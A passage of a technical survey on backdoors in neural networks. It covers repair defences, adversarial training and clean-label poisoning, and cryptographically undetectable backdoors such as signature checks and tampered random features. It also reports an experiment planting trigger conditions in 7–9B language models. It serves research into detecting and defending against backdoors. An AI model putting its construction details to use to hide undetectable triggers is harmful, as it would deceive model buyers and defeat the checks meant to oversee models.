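Repairs can also harm unpoisoned networks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences. Most of the papers don't discuss what a defence does to an unpoisoned network. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of unpoisoned networks, averaged over several architectures, was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, which searches for universal perturbations and trains the network to resist them. Accuracy was 82.4% with BaDExpert, which screens inputs instead of repairing the network.

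On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, both repairs severely reduced accuracy. The only defence that worked well there was MetaSift, which sorts the data before training to avoid a backdoor rather than remove one afterwards. Networks trained with MetaSift were 66 to 80% accurate, and triggers succeeded at most 1% of the time. The survey notes that it used every method's default settings, which probably understates what some of them can do.

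In ten repeated trials with a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the trigger's success rate varied widely for more than half the defences. A single repaired network is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works, and this applies to each network in the BAN and NAD table above. Only about 58% of the surveyed papers included tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

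If a repair can halve a clean network's accuracy, it could also shrink the network's margins. This makes it harder to attribute weaknesses found after repair to poisoning, because none of the reactivation experiments described here applied the same repair to a clean network for comparison.

### Cutting out one direction

Karayalçin and colleagues provide the best evidence that a backdoor can be a separable part of a network. Their edit to the weights of vision transformers, described in the previous section, disabled nearly all the triggers with little loss of clean accuracy and no retraining.

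The edited networks also classified most triggered images correctly, with an average accuracy of 64.7%, compared with 2.1% before the edit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.6% on triggered images and 93.9% on clean ones. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 51.4% against 78.0%, partly because the edit failed on blended triggers there. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least some of the remaining gap to the trigger itself, which covers or distorts part of the image.

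This is close to what we would expect if the backdoor were one bad link in an otherwise sound network. But finding the direction requires the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues didn't test whether the edited networks would quickly relearn the backdoor. An edit that only blocks the path from the trigger to the answer might leave earlier layers still able to detect the trigger.

### Unlearning adversarial examples

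An owner who doesn't know the trigger can use adversarial examples in its place. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, by Mu and colleagues, relies on a poisoned network's tendency to classify adversarial examples as the target class. It generates these examples with untargeted PGD and fine-tunes the network on them with their true labels. If the perturbations activate the backdoor, this resembles fine-tuning on correctly labelled triggered images. A second round of fine-tuning on ordinary images then restores accuracy.

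Using clean images equal to 5% of the training data, Mu and colleagues' method reduced the success rates of five triggers on CIFAR-10 from about 99–100% to 0.5–1.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data reduced the success rates to 4–13%, so the adversarial examples account for only the last part of the improvement. They made a much larger difference on Tiny ImageNet, where the BadNets trigger still worked 99.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1.7% of the time after the method was applied.

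The method can also start without any data known to be clean. It first repairs the network using a random sample of the poisoned training set, then compares the class scores that the poisoned and repaired networks give each training image. Images on which the two networks agree are probably clean, so they form the sample for the next round. This worked almost as well for four of the five triggers on CIFAR-10 but left BadNets at 11.3%. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are still selected, and a few are enough to preserve the backdoor when the trigger is a visible patch.

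If the method works by activating the backdoor, it should work less well on networks where untargeted perturbations rarely reach the target class, such as those of Abad and colleagues. One could also test this explanation by fine-tuning a poisoned network on adversarial examples made for a clean network. If those examples worked equally well, the benefit would come from adversarial training in general.

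Wei and colleagues based Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) on a more precise account of which adversarial examples matter. They start from the bound mentioned earlier. If the trigger's change is a permitted perturbation, the attack success rate, R_bd, can't exceed the adversarial risk, R_adv, which here means the share of images that some permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify. But reducing adversarial risk as a whole lowers accuracy, and most of the errors it includes are unrelated to the trigger.

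Wei and colleagues tighten the bound by comparing the network under repair with the original poisoned one. Suppose the trigger worked on an image before the repair and still works now. Both networks then assign the triggered image to the same wrong class, which makes it what Wei and colleagues call a shared adversarial example. For these images, the repair only has to eliminate errors that the two networks share. For the few images on which the trigger never worked, any adversarial example still counts. If R_sub is the share of images with an error of either kind, then

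R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv.

SAU searches for perturbations that mislead both networks into the same answer, then trains the repaired network to stop giving it. If the poisoned network's wrong answer to a perturbed image is class c, the repaired network pays a penalty of

−log(1 − p_c),

where p_c is the probability it gives to c. The penalty falls as p_c falls, whichever class gains the probability instead.

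SAU's perturbations could change each colour value by at most 0.2, and this bound explains one clear failure. WaNet's warp averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where it failed. But the bound can't explain why SAU reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate from 95.0% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10, since that trigger is a white square that can change a pixel by up to 1. Perhaps smaller perturbations activate some of the same neurons as the square, so training against them weakens the response to both.

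Because its penalty allows any answer except the poisoned network's, SAU can keep an image out of the target class without making the network recognise it. After SAU, the blended trigger succeeded on only 6.1% of CIFAR-10 images, but the network classified just 64.9% of triggered images correctly, compared with 91.0% of clean images. The trigger itself may have obscured some of the triggered images. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found a similar pattern when it used perturbations to reactivate backdoors in repaired traffic-sign networks. SAU kept more images out of the target class than two other repairs did, but the share of perturbed images classified correctly differed little among the three.

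## Does adversarial training protect against backdoors or invite them?

Adversarial training can block triggers that resemble the perturbations it uses, but it can also make small patch triggers easier to plant, especially when the poisoned images keep their true labels. This suggests that backdoors and adversarial weakness are separate defects, since adversarial training should otherwise reduce both.

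The previous section covered repairing networks that had already learned a backdoor. In most of the experiments in this section, the owner trains adversarially from the start, unaware that an attacker has poisoned some of the data.

### A robust network with a working backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. The attack was clean-label, and its trigger was a patch in the bottom-right corner of the image, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

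| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is good evidence against the idea of a single defect. Its backdoor worked almost every time, yet its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for an unpoisoned network. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and Weng and colleagues used a weaker attack of only 5 steps. Still, a working backdoor evidently doesn't prevent a network from becoming fairly robust to small perturbations.

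The poisoning rate was 5%, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. (Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has only about 0.1% of the images, so it is unclear what 5% means there.) But adversarial training also helped much weaker attacks. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger and 5% poisoned, it raised the success rate from 31.1% to 69.8%.

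In their supplement, Weng and colleagues varied the strength of PGD, replaced it with a single-step attack, switched to the L2 norm and doubled the width of the networks. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate every time, though with the single-step attack on ImageNet the rate reached only 18.8%. They also tried interval bound propagation, which trains a network using guaranteed limits on how much any permitted perturbation can change its outputs. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8%.

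Besides robustness, the network's architecture clearly affects these results. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training, raised the backdoor's success rate to 99.6% while accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. On MNIST, a network with both denoising layers and adversarial training was 90.6% accurate under PGD, but its backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time, barely more often than the ordinary network's. The tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

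### Trade-off or change of features?

Weng and colleagues explain their results with saliency maps, which showed that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can recognise. They argue that a trigger is a feature of this kind.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In summing up the case for accepting it, the meta-reviewer called the phenomenon "definitely of interest" but thought "trade-off" might not be the best description. The meta-reviewer suggested instead that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

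This reading fits the way clean-label attacks work. An ordinary network can recognise most of the poisoned airplanes from many small visual details, so it relies little on the patch. Adversarial training makes the fragile details useless, because PGD alters them at every step. But PGD can't erase a white square with changes of 8/255, so the square remains a reliable sign of an airplane. Adversarial training therefore has roughly the same effect on every image that Turner and colleagues achieved by distorting the airplanes, and it requires no effort from the attacker.

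If this is right, adversarial training should help attackers much less when they can change labels. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how these dirty-label attacks fare under adversarial training, but the published paper doesn't include that test. Dirty-label patches already worked on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.1% of ImageNet images after ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly have made them more effective. Another reviewer objected that the only evidence for the explanation was an example image.

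Weng and colleagues also tested a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they regard as a fragile, pixel-level feature. Adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, which seems to contradict their explanation. However, setting a blue value to zero can change it by much more than the training budget of 8/255. A feature may survive adversarial training because it is large compared with that budget, whether or not people find it meaningful.

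### Harder to filter, easier to reconstruct

Adversarial training also affected defences against backdoors, including spectral signatures, which tries to remove poisoned images before the final training run by looking for unusual internal features. On CIFAR-10, with adversarial training and clean-label patches, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, respectively 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images it removed were poisoned. Poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well.

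Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, worked better. Weng and colleagues tested it on a complex watermark spread over the image. After Neural Cleanse repaired the networks, the watermark still worked on 39.8% of ImageNet images in an ordinary network and 4.0% in an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 39.3% and 1.2%. A likely reason is that robust networks have interpretable gradients, which Sun and colleagues obtained by smoothing. However, the ordinary networks had dirty-label backdoors and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label backdoors, which may account for some of the difference.

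### Matching the training to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, suspected that the outcome depends on which perturbations the owner trains against. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with several kinds of perturbation, including spatial ones, which move pixels instead of changing their values.

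Gao and colleagues confirmed Weng and colleagues' finding for clean-label patches when they trained with L∞ perturbations. The attack's success rate rose with the perturbation budget and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Gao and colleagues say that the earlier paper "ignored the effects of perturbation budgets", but its supplement includes a CIFAR-10 network trained at 16/255, in which the patch still worked 100% of the time. Weng and colleagues' backdoor may have survived because they poisoned 5% of the data, ten times as much as Gao and colleagues did.

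Spatial training worked much better against patches, cutting the success rate to 3.0%. Its clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch too much for the network to learn it. The shifts have to be adversarial, since random shifts that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 45.0%.

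Blended triggers showed the opposite pattern. Spatial training reduced their success to only about 80%, while L∞ training at 4/255 reduced it from 98.5% to 4.6%. This is more protection than the theory guarantees, since the blended trigger changed pixels by up to about 25/255, well outside the training budget.

A linear model gives a rough idea of why L∞ training stops a faint pattern but not a patch. Suppose the network detects the trigger with weights w, and the trigger changes the image by δ. The trigger then raises the target class's score by w · δ, which is at most

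max|δ| · ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A perturbation with L∞ budget ε can raise the same score by ε‖w‖₁ on an image without the trigger. It can therefore reproduce at least a share ε / max|δ| of the trigger's effect. For the blended trigger at 4/255, that is at least 16%. For a patch that changes values by 1, it can be as little as 1.6%. Relying on the blended pattern therefore makes the network do noticeably worse on its adversarial training images, whereas relying on the patch costs it very little.

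A model's owner doesn't usually know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined small spatial and L∞ perturbations in adversarial training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to 56.2%, and a random blended pattern still triggered the backdoor on 22.9% of images.

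The combined training is also less reliable against heavy poisoning. In their 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues report that it greatly weakened patch backdoors at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% but didn't eliminate them. In the earlier preprint, they tried to design poison that would survive L∞ training at 8/255, but the resulting backdoors worked less than 3% of the time. The same method worked only 48.7% of the time against ordinary training, though, so a more capable attacker might do better.

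### When the trigger fits inside the budget

Adversarial training protects best when the perturbations it allows are large enough to include the whole trigger. Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST with a faint "X" in the top-left corner, which changed no pixel by more than 0.3. They gave the marked images false labels and trained adversarially with the same L∞ limit of 0.3. The backdoor worked on 100% of images after ordinary training, at every poisoning rate from 5 to 30%, but on at most 5% after adversarial training, or 6% for one of the ten target classes.

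The reason is that each marked image lies within the budget of the original. A network that gives the same answer throughout the budget can't assign the true class to the original and the attacker's class to the marked copy. It has to get one of them wrong, and there are far more clean images than marked ones. The training errors fit this account, since they suggest that the network learned almost none of the false labels. Without poisoning, its predictions differed from the labels on 2% of the training data. With digit 0 as the target, that figure rose to 7% at a poisoning rate of 5% and to 33% at a rate of 30%.

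These experiments also include an unpoisoned network with the same adversarial training, a control that is rare in this field. PGD fooled it on 9% of test images. It fooled the poisoned networks on 9 to 11% at poisoning rates up to 20%, so poisoning hardly reduced robustness in that range. The rise to 19% at the highest rate matches the one in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, which probably reports the same test. The backdoor barely worked even at that rate, so the false labels are a more likely cause of the rise than the trigger.

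When the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, Wei and colleagues' bound limits the attack success rate whether or not the labels are correct. The limit is about 9% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarially trained networks still misclassify about half of all images under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, so the bound would allow a trigger to work about half the time.

### Filtering and robust learning

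Manoj and Blum also prove that adversarial training can expose poisoning under four assumptions. The learner must know which changes the attacker may make to an input, and none of these changes may alter its true class. The learner must also be able to find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, the share of inputs that some permitted change can make a classifier misclassify. Finally, the possible patterns of robust errors must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a family of functions can label data. With enough data, the learner then either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or sees a suspiciously high robust loss and rejects the training set.

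They then show that filtering out poisoned data and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. Suppose up to a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean points but removes enough poisoned ones that some classifier has a low robust loss on the remaining data. Minimising robust loss on that data then gives a classifier that is also robust on new inputs.

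In the other direction, a learning method that still produces a robust classifier when a share 2α of its data is poisoned, with α at most 1/6, can be used to build a filter for datasets with a poisoned share of α. Manoj and Blum call the factor-of-two mismatch between the two results a limitation of their analysis.

This equivalence concerns what is possible with enough data. It doesn't mean that adversarial training alone will succeed or that an efficient filter exists. It also doesn't cover triggers like Weng and colleagues' white square, which lie outside the changes the owner trained against.

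### Natural backdoors in robust networks

Robust networks can have backdoors even if nobody poisoned them. Tao and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in five ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets. At small budgets, they consistently found patches that worked on more than 70% of images. At a budget of 5, the patch exceeded their size limit, so they didn't count it. That network was only 56.1% accurate on clean images, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary one.

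We shouldn't expect these budgets to rule out patches. If the 22-by-22-pixel patch that controlled an ordinary VGG16 network changes each colour value by 0.5, its L2 size is about 19, nearly four times the largest budget.

The results were less regular for triggers that change an image's style, which worked on 20% of images at a budget of 1 but 60% at a budget of 3. There was only one network at each budget, so the rise could be due to chance, but more robustness to small perturbations evidently doesn't guarantee more resistance to natural backdoors.

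### What the watermark theorem proves

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study a more abstract relation between backdoors and robustness. Their backdoors are watermarks, which a model's owner plants in order to recognise stolen copies later. They prove that for every learning task, at least one of the following exists, where ε is the error rate allowed on ordinary inputs:

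- **Watermark:** a classifier with error at most ε and a set of test inputs that look ordinary. Someone who has the classifier but little computing power gets more than 2ε of these inputs wrong, while someone with enough computing power to train a new classifier can do better.
- **Adversarial defence:** a classifier with error at most ε and an alarm that normally stays silent on ordinary inputs but goes off if an attacker supplies inputs on which the error exceeds 7ε.
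- **Transferable attack:** a set of inputs that look ordinary but on which every defender with a given amount of computing power gets more than 2ε wrong, whatever model they train.

Computing power here means the size of the circuit that carries out the computation. If a circuit of size S can learn the task, the theorem guarantees watermarks or defences only against opponents whose circuits are somewhat smaller than √S.

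The proof sets up a game between someone who plants watermarks and someone who tries to remove them. If the remover does well when both play optimally, a defender can use the remover's strategy. The defender trains a classifier, runs the removal strategy on incoming inputs, and raises an alarm if the strategy detects a watermark or if its answers often differ from the classifier's. If the remover does badly, the task has either a watermark or a transferable attack.

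A task can have both a watermark and a defence, so the theorem doesn't show that making a model robust must also make it vulnerable to backdoors. Głuch and colleagues construct such tasks with bounded VC dimension, although their watermarks are secure only against opponents with very little computing power. Their defence is also quite different from adversarial training, since it can abstain and has to handle inputs that may be far from any real image. The theorem therefore can't establish whether training against PGD makes a network more likely to learn a white square as a trigger.

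### When the two kinds of robustness part

The experiments suggest that robustness to perturbations and robustness to backdoors improve together when the training perturbations can imitate or destroy the trigger. The first can improve without the second when the perturbations can do neither and adversarial training makes the ordinary features less useful. This is more likely when the poisoned images keep their true labels, because the network can then use either the trigger or the ordinary features to predict the label. To separate the effects of perturbation type and labelling, one could plant the same patch at the same poisoning rate with true and false labels, then train one set of networks against L∞ perturbations and another against spatial ones.

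More recent clean-label attacks would make good test cases because their triggers are much fainter than a white square. *Checkerboard* (2026) adds a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel across the whole image, changing pixel values by at most 10/255. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 95.72%. The usual adversarial training limit of 8/255 is slightly below this trigger's maximum, but in the linear model above, PGD could still reproduce at least 80% of the trigger's effect. We should therefore expect adversarial training to weaken the attack, even though the poisoned images are correctly labeled.

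*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests the same. Its theoretical analysis closely links the effectiveness of clean-label attacks to a model's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. If that link holds for faint triggers in general, adversarial training should make them harder to plant, which is the opposite of what Weng and colleagues found for patches.

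## Can a backdoor be made that only its owner can use?

In theory, an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that nobody else can use, and in some models one that nobody else can detect. Sun and colleagues concluded from their experiments that secret backdoors don't exist, but they studied poisoned networks. An attacker who only tampers with the data has much less control over what a network learns than one who controls training.

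*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the company keeps a secret key. For a fee, the company tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the classifier approves the loan.

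### What "secret" means

A backdoor in this theory consists of two procedures. The first trains a model h̃ and produces a secret key k. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the model puts in the other class. With the classes written as −1 and +1,

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The white square makes the same change to every image, but this definition also allows a different change for each input.

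The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from a model h that honest training would have produced. Suppose a test A outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|.

A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the advantage over guessing in telling a backdoored model from a clean one shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is a security parameter such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With query access, the test can only submit inputs and read the answers. With full access, it can also read every weight, so a backdoor may be undetectable with query access and obvious with full access.

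A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has seen it in use can make a new backdoored input hardly more often than someone who has only the model. The observer may ask for backdoored versions of as many inputs as she likes before trying to make a new one herself. The definition compares her with someone who has only the model because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can find. The white square is replicable because anyone who sees one triggered image can copy the square.

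### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures, which let people check who wrote a message. The signer creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. They use the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

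The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the backdoor doesn't lower accuracy.

An outsider would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so the backdoor is undetectable with query access. It is also non-replicable, because a new backdoored input would need a new signature, and old signatures don't help anyone forge one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

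Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check and remove it, but they still can't use the backdoor because the weights contain only the verification key.

If an attacker added such a backdoor to a clean network, the tests in earlier sections would not detect it. PGD would find the same margins as before, and untargeted perturbations would be no more likely to reach the attacker's class, because no efficient search would find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks disagree. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to weaken a model in any way that an outsider can measure.

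### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction remains undetectable even with full access to the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model, the random Fourier feature network. This network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)), where g is a random vector and b is a random offset.

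The company can run exactly the algorithm the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. It draws the vectors g so that each g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and

cos(θ + (2j + 1)π) = −cos θ

for any whole number j. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

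Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a detector for this backdoor could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The honest and backdoored models differ only in how the company drew the vectors g. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could therefore train a model with them and run the detector on it to learn whether the vectors were truly random. Earlier work had shown that telling the two kinds of vectors apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are infeasible even for quantum computers, no efficient detector exists.

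A similar construction works for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries.

| Construction | Models | Undetectable with | Non-replicable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
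| Signatures | Any classifier | Query access | Yes | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer, cosine units | Full access | No | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer, ReLU units | Full access | No | Sparse PCA is hard |

The two random-feature backdoors are easy to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original to recover the key, then add it to other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with full access to the model.

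### Why poisoning is different

In the signature construction, the attacker writes an exact rule into the model, so an almost valid signature doesn't activate the backdoor. A poisoner supplies only training examples, and the rule that the model learns from them through ordinary training usually covers many patterns besides the original trigger, as Qiao and colleagues found with their 3-by-3 patches.

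Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this difference into a theorem. Let V(x) be 1 if x should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains on a set S of examples labelled according to V. Write B(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the backdoor behaviour on x. If the attack succeeds, then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a good approximation to V. It makes errors at a rate no higher than the backdoor's own error rate, whichever is worse, on triggered or untriggered inputs. Any poisoning attack that works is therefore also a method of learning the trigger rule from examples. An outsider with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoning can't plant it.

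Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to print a fixed phrase when a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. In one version, the condition depended on the number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and models trained to recover the condition from the same number of examples reached 85 to 93%. In the other version, the condition combined all 16 numbers using secret random weights, and learning it is a problem related to lattice cryptography. The attacker's models fitted 82 to 87% of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the models trained to recover the condition did no better than guessing.

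The theorem assumes the outsider has labelled examples of the trigger, but the outsider in Sun and colleagues' work doesn't. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples from the poisoned model, using a tool that searches for likely triggers. The backdoor in this test needed up to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the outsider needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. A complicated trigger may therefore stay secret in practice because outsiders can't get good examples of it.

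The theorem has two other limits. It covers dirty-label poisoning, in which the labels carry the information about the trigger, but not clean-label attacks, in which the images carry it. It also doesn't rule out a poisoned backdoor whose trigger outsiders can recognise but not make, just as someone can check a digital signature without being able to sign. But a model would have to learn the signature check from training examples, which seems very unlikely given how the models failed on the harder condition.

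### Fooling the model without the key

Even if no outsider can find the key, outsiders may still be able to fool the model. Adding a signature check to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network leaves it as easy to attack with PGD as before. Sun and colleagues' practical warning is that people other than the poisoner can exploit the model. That would still be true, but it would be equally true of the clean network.

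Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key still gives its owner an advantage. For inputs with d coordinates, their backdoor needs a change of length about d^ε, where ε can be very small, whereas they estimated that ordinary adversarial examples need about √d. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the random Fourier construction, outsiders can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so they don't need the key.

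Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor with a proven advantage for its owner, though it has a different effect. It makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The network's first layer multiplies the n input values by a fixed random matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer picks a secret vector z and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Then

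A(x + z) ≈ Ax

for every input x. If lattice problems are hard, no outsider can efficiently find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The owner's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Even a detector with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of only about √(m/n).

These guarantees need a large compression ratio n/m. In a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable. The later layers must also preserve distances fairly well, which rules out most ordinary classifiers. This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees both x and x + z learns z.

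### What this means for certifying robustness

The bank can check accuracy by testing the model on a random sample of applications, but it can't check robustness this way. Suppose a training method always produced models with no adversarial examples. A malicious company could add a signature backdoor to such a model, so that every input had a misclassified neighbour. Any efficient test based on queries would give the same result for both models, so a test that passed the original would also pass the backdoored one.

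The result is narrower for tests that read the weights. Interval bound propagation, for example, would fail to certify a network containing a signature check. A backdoor must be undetectable even with full access to defeat every efficient test of this kind, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved this undetectability only for the random-feature models. In those models, the backdoor works even if the output layer is trained with a method designed for robustness, because the key reverses the features before they reach that layer.

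### Towards realistic networks

Several groups have tried to make these constructions more practical. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature approach to image classification, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the random-feature version. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others that covers a class of neural networks and language models, even when an inspector has full access to the model. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs to hide how they work, which is still far too slow to use. The honest models must also contain scrambled programs, so they don't resemble ordinary networks.

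In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a sparse signal in the final-layer weights of ordinary trained image classifiers and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, their trigger worked on 93.5% of images with a ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a vision transformer. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably do better as the layers grow.

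That proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original rather than with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that honest training doesn't produce such noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that still works properly, but a cautious buyer might reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 points of accuracy. If the noisy copies give the same answers as the original, as the proof requires, a large enough drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

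Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor without adding noise. They find a direction in a trained network's features that separates two classes, strengthen the network's response to it, and compute a trigger that pushes images along it. They only conjecture that nobody can detect the change. They argue that every trained network already contains such directions, so an attacker only has to find one. That makes the backdoor harder to tell from a natural feature but less exclusive, since anyone with the weights and some images of both classes could look for the same direction.

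### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Model owners who can't detect a backdoor might try to remove it anyway, for example by fine-tuning every model they receive. Goldwasser and colleagues show that fine-tuning can fail. An attacker can replace any network with three copies of itself that vote on the answer. Changing one weight affects at most one vote, so it never changes the outcome. All the gradients are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. The owner would probably notice that training had no effect, but would still have to find another way to remove the backdoor.

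A second option is randomised smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over random noise added to the input. Even if the model is malicious, this guarantees similar answers for any two inputs that are close compared with the amount of noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who cares about one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on the inputs around it, so that averaging returns the wrong answer. This causes no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

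Their alternative is to query the model far from the suspect input, x*. Suppose the correct answer is nearly a linear function of the input. The owner draws two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary input. The owner then queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at x*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The attacker can't corrupt the answers at many of these points without failing an accuracy test, so the method works even if no one knows whether the model has a backdoor.

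The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions n, but the errors grow in proportion to n. In the basic version, the model's answers must usually be 20n times more accurate than the final answer needs to be. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, that is about 61,000 times. More importantly, the class of a photograph is far from a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, but none for image classification.

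The client could also prevent the backdoor by checking the training itself, using a cryptographic proof that the company ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The client would have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from, because the random-feature backdoors require tampering only with those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training, and the proof doesn't help a client who relies on the company to choose the algorithm.

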